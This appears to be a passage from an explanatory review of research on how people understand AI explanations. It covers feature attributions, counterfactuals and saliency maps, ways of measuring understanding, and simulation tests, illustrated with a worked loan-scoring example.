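The argument makes the strong assumption that the model has already made the best use of its information, which real models may not do. It is also limited to explanations that come from the model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest adding facts about the model's record, such as how often it is right when a particular word matters most.

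People who know something about the task can check whether a model uses relevant information and uses it in the right direction. For example, a loan officer may see that missed payments lowered an applicant's score. If the officer knows that one payment was missed because of the bank's mistake, the explanation shows that this knowledge matters to the decision. The officer learns nothing from the explanation alone about whether the applicant will repay.

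In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when participants disagreed with how an AI had used a feature, they treated this as evidence against its prediction. One participant predicting incomes worked out a person's "career stage" from their age, education and profession, and used it to argue that the AI had given age too little weight.

An explanation might also teach people something new about the task. Chen and colleagues describe a set of Chicago hotel reviews in which the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, partly because people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Few readers would expect this, but if an explanation highlighted the word, someone who worked out the reason could use it to judge other reviews.

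In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues hid the names of the inputs from some participants to keep them from using their intuition. All participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, with the help of an AI prediction and a note on which input had mattered more. The researchers had made up both the predictions and the notes. Participants who saw the person's age and education labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

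Among the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that education mattered more than age and that both went with higher income. The input the AI cited had some effect on how often these people agreed with it, but its prediction had a much larger effect. When the AI predicted what they would probably have guessed, they agreed with it 91% of the time if it cited education and 84% if it cited age. When it predicted the opposite, they agreed no more than 25% of the time, whichever input it cited.

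### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

People also use their assumptions to fill gaps in an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, a chart ranking inputs by overall importance shows whether glucose matters most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

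Participants did best on statements that the explanation settled when they saw a chart of how two inputs affected one person's result (85% correct), followed by the importance ranking (68%), a counterfactual explanation (53%) and the full model (50%). They were much worse at recognising what an explanation left open. Only 39% did so for the counterfactual, and fewer for the other three. People often assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual or a two-input chart were the most important.

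Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. Their results only partly support this, because although the full model was the hardest to understand, participants did not recognise its gaps significantly better than those of the two charts. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because people seldom expect "cannot infer" to be the right answer to a question. Participants chose it fewer than two times out of eight on average, when it was correct four times.

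The refused loan applicant could easily fill gaps in the same way. Suppose the lender sends her the feature attribution "missed payments: −3". The −3 comes from comparing her two missed payments with the average applicant's one, but the message doesn't mention the average applicant.

| What she may conclude | What is true of the formula |
|---|---|
| Her two missed payments cost her 3 points. | They cost her 6 points. |
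| A clean record would have added 3 points to her score. | It would have added 6 points. |
| Someone whose attribution is "missed payments: 0" has a clean record. | That person has missed one payment and lost 3 points for it. |
| Missed payments matter most for everyone. | For an applicant with an income of $20,000 and one missed payment, the attribution is −8 for income and 0 for missed payments. |
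| People who miss payments are less likely to repay a loan. | The formula subtracts the points whether or not this is so. |

It may well be true that people who miss payments are less likely to repay, but the attribution gives her no evidence for it.

The lender could add a warning about what the number does not mean, but Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that most explanations leave out too much to list. They suggest pairing explanations so that each fills gaps in the other, although they have not yet tested this on users. The lender could follow the attribution with the counterfactual that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The applicant would then know she hadn't needed a clean record, but she could still misread the −3, because neither explanation mentions the average applicant.

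### From beliefs about the model to beliefs about the world

A counterfactual explanation describes what would change a system's output, and people can mistake this for what would change the real outcome. The difference hardly matters when a lender's formula decides who gets a loan. If one fewer missed payment would have changed the formula's output, the refused applicant would have got the loan. But a system that only predicts salaries doesn't affect what people earn, so a change that would raise its prediction might not raise their pay.

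In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Others learned this and also received a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about an AI.

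People who received the explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors, including buying the plant. The exceptions were getting an advanced degree and changing sector, which people tended to recommend anyway. The explanations did not make people think the factors were better predictors of salary, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second, larger experiment. Some participants may simply have taken the mention of a plant as a hint that plants matter, much as people assumed that irrelevant details about the student David must affect his grades.

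The second experiment also tested a remedy, a note telling some participants that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Participants who read the note made recommendations no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

Feature attributions can also change what people believe about the world, and the change can last after they stop using the AI. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people played a game in which they decided whether to invest money with borrowers who might not repay it. They judged each borrower by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Participants made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's predictions, then ten more alone. During the middle stage, some also saw LIME attributions.

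The attributions showed that the AI counted competitiveness heavily against borrowers and patience heavily in their favour. Seeing the attributions increased the weight people gave competitiveness in the final stage by about 149% of its starting weight, and the weight they gave patience by about 59%. The predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed the traits. At the start, participants had relied most on agreeableness, which the AI hardly used. Those shown the attributions relied on agreeableness less while the attributions were visible, but went back to it afterwards.

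The lessons people drew from the attributions made their decisions worse. In the final stage, they made the most profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions. Both groups had started at about 60%. Participants were already wary of very competitive borrowers, and the attributions led them to reject too many who would have repaid.

Bauer and colleagues found a similar pattern among 153 property experts, who estimated how much features such as a balcony added to the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They describe the change in an expert's belief as a weighted average:

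New belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

After seeing the SHAP values, the experts moved their beliefs about a quarter of the way towards them, which corresponds to an a of about 0.75. For example, if an expert thought a balcony added €100 and the SHAP value was €500, the new belief would be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = €200. But a SHAP value describes the model, so it is only as good a guide to the housing market as the model is.

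When the experts already agreed with the AI on whether a feature raised or lowered the price, their new beliefs followed the SHAP values about 50% more closely. This bias did not appear when they had been unsure of their original belief. Explanations may therefore be least effective at correcting the mistakes that people are most confident about.

At the end of the study, the experts had no help when they priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. The explanations had covered only Frankfurt and Cologne, but Bauer and colleagues report that the changes in belief carried over to this kind of related but different task.

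## How can one tell whether a person understands a system?

The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' study changed their beliefs about flats after seeing SHAP values, but their new beliefs weren't necessarily better. To find out whether an explanation has helped someone understand a system, researchers have to decide what counts as understanding and how to measure it.

### Knowing that and knowing how

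*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding by what a person can do, an approach it takes from Speith and colleagues. On this view, people understand something if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. These abilities range from recognising content to designing it.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into two types. Comprehension is "knowing that", which a person can put into words, and enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension might notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing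 that mistake takes deep enabledness.

The same division works for the lender's formula, under which an applicant needs 10 points to get a loan.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that | The lender looks at income, missed payments and time in the job. | A high income can make up for missed payments, so two people with the same payment record can get different decisions. |
| Knowing how | Given the formula, the person can work out a new applicant's score. | The person can find several ways for a refused applicant to reach 10 points, or change the formula so that income counts for less. |

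The two views overlap, because stating a fact is also an ability. Both give researchers something to test. But a definition that requires only one ability is easy to meet, since someone who could only pick out the formula's three inputs from a list might count as understanding it. Dividing understanding into types makes it easier to see what a particular test leaves out.

A person can know how to use something without knowing much about how it works. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit, knowledge that also helps them understand many other devices. The friend's tip that the lender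 rejects anyone with two missed payments gave the refused applicant only a functional model of the lender.

Kulesza and colleagues also distinguish how generally an understanding applies (completeness) from how accurately it describes a particular case (soundness). "The lender prefers people with high incomes and clean records" is true in general but too vague to settle most cases. "Someone with $50,000, two missed payments and three years in her job scores 7" is exact but covers only one kind of applicant.

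How much a person needs to understand depends on what they want to do. The applicant mainly needs to know how to get a loan next time, but a regulator checking the formula for discrimination needs to know every input and how it affects the decision. A test that suits one of them may therefore be a poor measure of the other's understanding.

### Testing with experts, with volunteers or with nobody

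Tests also differ in how closely they resemble real use. The computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests experts on the actual task. For example, loan officers could decide on real applications with and without explanations, and researchers could compare how many of the borrowers repaid.
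- **Human-grounded evaluation** tests lay people on a simplified task. Online volunteers might predict what the lender would decide about invented applicants.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. A researcher computes a score, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, and treats it as a sign of quality.

The first level is the most informative but also the slowest and most expensive. Most XAI researchers seem to work at the third. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made the largest count so far in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They set aside 16 that were off topic, checked the rest by hand,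 and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The true share is probably higher. The search accepted words such as "human" or "user" only when they came just before one of a few other words, including "experiment", "test" and "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be 7%. They cite a smaller survey by Nauta and colleagues, which covered a different set of 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated a method with users.

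Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many researchers asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

### Why asking people is not enough

The psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues have proposed more careful questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and understanding. On a typical scale, participants rate a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings help show whether people like an explanation, which may affect whether they read it. But they measure understanding only if people can judge accurately how well they understand.

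Psychologists had reason to doubt this long before XAI became popular. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
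2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

In several versions of the experiment, participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers found the illusion in experts and children too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil describes lay people's understanding of how things work as coarse and full of gaps, and says that most people overestimate it.

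People may overestimate how well they understand a machine because they can name its parts. The illusion may also arise because people get little practice at explaining mechanisms, and because it is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether one has recalled a country's capital correctly. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. The question of whether someone understands "how the AI works" can likewise be about using it or about its mechanism.

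AI may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that this illusion will grow as information becomes easier to get.

Feature attributions seem especially likely to cause the illusion, because they name every part and give each one a number. They also hide how the effect of one input depends on the others, as it does in many models, because they give only one number per input in each case. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Their participants played private lenders who saw an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, made the estimates from seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw 16 loan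 requests at a time in a spreadsheet, which used SHAP to color each fact red if it had raised the estimated risk and blue if it had lowered it. They could call up new requests or enter an invented borrower to see what the AI would predict.

Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. The online group first spent up to five minutes with the AI's predictions and no explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI made its predictions, and took an eight-question test. Six questions were forward simulations, in which a person predicts the system's output on a new input. In the other two, participants picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Finally, they saw how their answers compared with the AI's. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

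| Stage just completed | On a video call (40 people) | Alone online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the AI | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant that participants thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. The online group rated their understanding above 4 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations raised their ratings further. But they then answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. The people on the video call averaged 2.85.

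The results for the video-call group look much like Rozenblit and Keil's, since 48% of its members lowered their rating after writing their account. Writing had no significant effect on the online group, who spent less time on every stage. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results, which is unsurprising for people who learn they have failed a test. The study therefore shows that people overestimated what they knew, but not that they will notice this when asked to explain it. Participants took the test only once, so the study also can't show whether their real understanding improved along with their ratings when they saw the explanations.

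Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how they went wrong. They tended to turn a few striking cases into general rules. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, left out the effect of other inputs, such as gender. All six realised that the inputs affected one another, but they often misjudged how much.

Technical training doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which Chromik and colleagues cite, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists and machine learning engineers using tools that explain models with charts. The specialists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems with the data or the model, although this is one of the main reasons for using such tools. The charts seem to have encouraged them to rely on quick impressions instead of analysing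 the model carefully.

Explanations can also affect what people believe a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence. The researchers secretly removed the colour from some pictures before giving them to the systems. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, so a good explanation might have helped them work out that the system could not see colours. The researchers used only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the grey one.

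Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the same answers with explanations. Both groups rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the general scene, and how competent it was overall. For the grey pictures, the average rating for recognising colours was about 1.7 out of 5 without explanations and 2.2 with them. The rating for overall competence rose from about 1.7 to 2.0. Sieker and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the systems seem more competent without revealing what was wrong with them.

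Part of the increase may have been justified. The rating for recognising shapes also rose, from about 2.2 to 2.8, and the shapes were still visible without colour. But the rating for colours should not have risen. The explanations may have misled people by mentioning colours that the systems could not see. When asked whether a picture had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, one system wrongly answered yes and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder". It had probably taken the word "yellow" from the question.

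The study also shows that a computed score can miss a problem people notice easily. Participants gave the systems high ratings for the colour pictures and low ratings for the grey ones. Sieker and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, to compare the systems' explanations with reference explanations. The average scores for the colour and grey pictures never differed by more than 0.02.

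### When the test is not the task

A researcher who distrusts ratings can test people instead, for example by asking them to predict the system's output, as Chromik and colleagues did. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decisions people would make with the system's help. They ran two experiments to test whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real tasks.

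Both experiments used an invented AI that assessed from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was correct about 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers by showing four other plates it classified as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had detected. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendations and explanations, 19 had only its recommendations, and 18 had no help.

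| | Proxy task: predict the AI's answer | Real task: judge the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% with similar plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

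Someone who had run only the proxy task would have expected people to prefer the similar plates and would have had no reason to think either explanation was better for catching mistakes. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught fewer mistakes with them. They also said they understood the AI's recommendations equally well with either explanation, so their ratings were no better a guide to performance than the proxy task. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

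Similar plates could make a mistake obvious to anyone who compared the photographs, as when the AI took churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. But the real task did not require people to compare them. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people avoid mental effort when they can. In the proxy task, participants had to study the explanations, and they preferred the similar plates, which they found less demanding. In the real task, they could accept the recommendation without studying the explanation, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent enough for them to do so. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

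Proxy tasks are still useful despite these results. A prediction test can show whether people have an accurate mental model of a system when they are paying attention to it, though not whether they will use that model when making a decision. The actual decision task in this study was also fairly artificial, since online workers judged photographs of food for a small payment. A doctor or loan officer might take more care.

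Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, which matched the results of the proxy-task experiment rather than the real-task one. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made participants think harder about them. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common way to observe how they use explanations, can change how they use them.

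## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

As Buçinca and colleagues found, a prediction test can be a poor guide to how people use a system's advice. But some people need to predict what a system will do. A broker who advises loan applicants has to know which of them the lender would accept, and a regulator wants to know how the lender would treat people who haven't applied yet. In tests, most explanations have improved people's predictions little or not at all, but a few have improved them a lot.

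### Two kinds of test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed careful versions of the two main tests. In **forward simulation**, people predict the system's output on new inputs:

1. Participants study 16 inputs and the system's output for each, without explanations.
2. They predict the outputs for a set of new inputs, without looking back at the first 16.
3. They study the first 16 again, this time with explanations.
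4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In **counterfactual simulation**, people see one decision and predict what the system would do if the input changed:

1. Participants see an input, the system's output and an edited copy of the input.
2. They predict the output for the edited copy.
3. After doing this for every input, they go through them all again, now with an explanation of each original output.

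In a counterfactual test, researchers might ask people what the lender would decide if the refused loan applicant earned $70,000. Her score would be 14 − 6 + 3 = 11, so the lender would approve her. Researchers use the same kind of test on explanations that language models write, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

In both tests, the effect of the explanations is a simple difference:

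Gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a participant in a forward test at first believes that the lender rejects anyone with two or more missed payments. She then reads an explanation that the refused applicant would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, an income of $65,000 or six years in the job.

| New applicant | Lender's decision | Her prediction before | Her prediction after |
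|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000, 2 missed payments, 3 years | 18 − 6 + 3 = 15, approve | Refuse (wrong) | Approve (right) |
| $50,000, 2 missed payments, 7 years | 10 − 6 + 7 = 11, approve | Refuse (wrong) | Approve (right) |
| $40,000, no missed payments, 3 years | 8 − 0 + 3 = 11, approve | Approve (right) | Approve (right) |
| $70,000, 3 missed payments, 4 years | 14 − 9 + 4 = 9, refuse | Refuse (right) | Approve (wrong) |
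| $30,000, no missed payments, 2 years | 6 − 0 + 2 = 8, refuse | Approve (wrong) | Approve (wrong) |

Her accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. The explanation corrected two mistakes, but it also led her to make a new one because she assumed $65,000 was enough for anyone.

Some researchers divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them, which gives 60 / 40 = 1.5 here. The same 20-point gain gives a smaller ratio when people start from a higher accuracy, so going from 80% to 100% gives only 1.25. If the system's output is a number, such as a price, researchers usually measure how far people's guesses are from it.

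### Scoring well without knowing the system

People can do well on a badly designed prediction test without learning anything about the system if the explanation reveals the answer. A LIME explanation often includes the probability that the model assigns to each label, so anyone who sees it can tell what the output was. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that explained the same cases they asked people to predict. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. Counterfactual tests can have a similar problem. If an explanation states that one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, people can predict the effect of that change without understanding the formula.

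People can also predict a system's outputs well by solving the task themselves. A good image classifier labels most dogs "dog", so anyone who can recognise a dog can usually predict the label. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), who include some of the researchers behind the theory of saliency maps described earlier, found that people do predict this way. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, they asked people which of two labels a classifier had given to each picture. Without explanations, people predicted 85% of its correct labels but only 33% of its mistakes. Another group saw example pictures and saliency maps, and predicted 79% of the correct labels and 44% of the mistakes. The test included twice as many mistakes as correct labels, so overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%.

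Hase and Bansal addressed this problem by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gives the true label then scores only 50%. Researchers can also count matches with the model and correct answers separately. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of a bird classifier, reports how often participants chose the classifier's answer and how often they chose the right species.

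Balancing the cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may make the same mistakes as the system. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with language models in place of human participants, a cheaper method that *ConSim* (2025) had proposed. On several balanced datasets, a language model predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To score 70%, it must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations did little to improve its predictions.

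*ConSim* had also hidden the class names behind labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model couldn't just solve the task itself. But Poché and colleagues found that explanations could then score well by revealing the hidden names. The best-scoring explanation in their test was just the name of the class, such as "surgeon", which contains no information about how the classifier works. These results are about language models, but people could also solve the task themselves or use explanations to work out the hidden names.

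### Five kinds of explanation, few clear gains

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that either classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used personal records to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, their predictions were correct about 63% of the time for the reviews and 71% for the records. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed this accuracy, in percentage points, with the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

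| Explanation | What it showed | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The weights of five words or facts | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output would probably stay the same | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that would change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

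Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points but did not improve forward ones. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods (the margin of error for LIME's gain was almost 9 points). With twenty comparisons, chance alone would also probably produce about one significant result.

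Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that everyone in studies of this kind made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so they may have improved through practice. Practice could have inflated the gains, but it would presumably have helped every group, and several groups hardly improved.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. The composite explanations were among the highest rated in both tasks, but they did not clearly improve predictions in either.

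One of the failures suggests why an accurate explanation may not help with prediction. The network had judged a review beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. In the edited copy, "bittersweet" had become "teary", and other words had changed too. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students with the edited one. The edited review was negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right after students had seen explanations of various kinds.

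Some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time of the forward test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this difficulty by giving people much more practice and testing them after every two practice cases. Their 173 participants predicted whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't predict the labels well just by judging the reviews themselves. After each practice prediction, participants saw the classifier's answer, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered. They could then edit the review and see how the output changed. On average, each person saw the outputs for about 225 versions of the reviews.

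Even so, no explanation significantly improved their predictions. For one classifier, a neural network called BERT that processes language, people correctly predicted the output 57% of the time without explanations and 56% to 61% of the time with them, depending on the kind of explanation. The other classifier was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula. People who saw its weights predicted correctly 55% of the time, compared with 53% for those who didn't.

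### Clear models, if they are small

The second classifier has a separate weight for each word, while the lender's formula has only three weights. That difference may explain the result for the classifier, even though researchers often describe weighted sums as easy to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people to test how much the number of inputs matters.

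In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with the help of a model. For some, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight facts about each flat. Both versions were weighted sums, and only some participants saw the weights. The two versions gave the same price for nearly every flat in the test, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model. After practising on ten flats, participants predicted the model's price for another twelve. They then saw the model's actual price and gave their own estimate.

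People best predicted what the two-input model would do when they could see its weights. But with the eight-input model, people who saw the weights made larger errors than any other group. A repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave the same results. A much smaller study by Bansal and colleagues had broadly consistent findings. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the study's 25 participants formed better mental models when a system had fewer irrelevant inputs, errors that were less random and a simpler boundary between its decisions.

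The people who could predict the model best did not use it better. They followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights, although everyone would have priced ordinary flats more accurately by accepting the model's price. They were also worse at correcting one large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who saw the weights, whether two or eight, lowered this price less than people who did not.

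Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for this. The weights may have distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Or people who had just predicted the model's price accurately may have stayed close to that number when making their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the weights tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price and started their own estimate from that.

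The third experiment asked people to estimate all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to predict the model's price, but people who saw the weights again corrected the mistake less. This suggests that staying close to their own prediction isn't the only reason. A message warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference, which fits the idea that the weights had distracted people.

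Being able to predict a model may also affect people's own estimates. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model gave estimates closer to the model's price than other people did, even before they had seen its price for that flat. The researchers suspect that they had learned the weights and were using them to price flats themselves.

### Where the system looks and what it sees there

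Colin and colleagues gave 1,150 people a forward test with three kinds of picture:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned to tell them apart by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Their overall shape doesn't distinguish them, so the classifier had to use details such as veins and edges.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** The classifier often confused these two species, which look alike.

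The researchers made sure that half of the classifier's answers for the huskies and the foxes were wrong. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new ones. Different people saw different explanations, which avoided the practice effect that Colin and colleagues had criticised. Nobody saw explanations while making predictions.

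The researchers compared six feature attribution methods. They also gave one group maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier, to check whether any coloured map would help by making people pay attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for three of the six methods.

| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
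|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 20 points for the huskies and wolves is one of the largest in this research, and most of it appeared after five pictures. None of the six methods helped for the foxes. The maps unrelated to the classifier brought no clear gain in any task, so the benefits of the other maps did not come from attention alone. No method was best across all three tasks. The basic saliency method gave no significant benefit for the huskies but was one of the best for the leaves.

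Colin and colleagues think the maps failed for the foxes because a map shows which part of a picture the classifier used, but not which feature of that part mattered. If a map highlights snow, the viewer can easily guess that the classifier uses snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness matters. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the study used only three sets of pictures, which also differed in other ways.

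In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people line charts that a simulated AI had labelled A or B, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but its position gave no clue to the answer, so participants had to work out for themselves what in the stretch determined the label. They practised on 20 charts, with feedback after each, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

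Among the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully correct, average accuracy was 69%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Few people scored near that average, since 23 got at least 16 of the 20 charts right and many of the others did little better than chance. The group was already above chance by the seventh practice chart, so those who worked out the rule seem to have done so quickly, while others did not benefit even from 20 rounds of feedback. When asked about the AI's rule, some participants described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show exactly how much they helped.

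### Predicting without understanding, and understanding without predicting

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well, only 12 correctly mentioned peaks or dips. Nine described a different pattern, such as an overall trend, and two described no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words because the chart was unfamiliar. Others may have learned to match shapes to labels without realising it. A high score on a prediction test is therefore good evidence that someone can predict similar cases, but weaker evidence that they could explain the system or recognise when its rule is bad.

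In Arora and colleagues' experiment, practising with one kind of explanation helped people change the labels that the classifier BERT gave to hotel reviews, but did not help them predict those labels. To change a label, participants edited the review without altering its opinion of the hotel. The people who got better at this had practised with lists of the 20 words most strongly linked to each label, which the researchers got from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. When the lists and highlights were gone, they changed BERT's label for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had practised without explanations.

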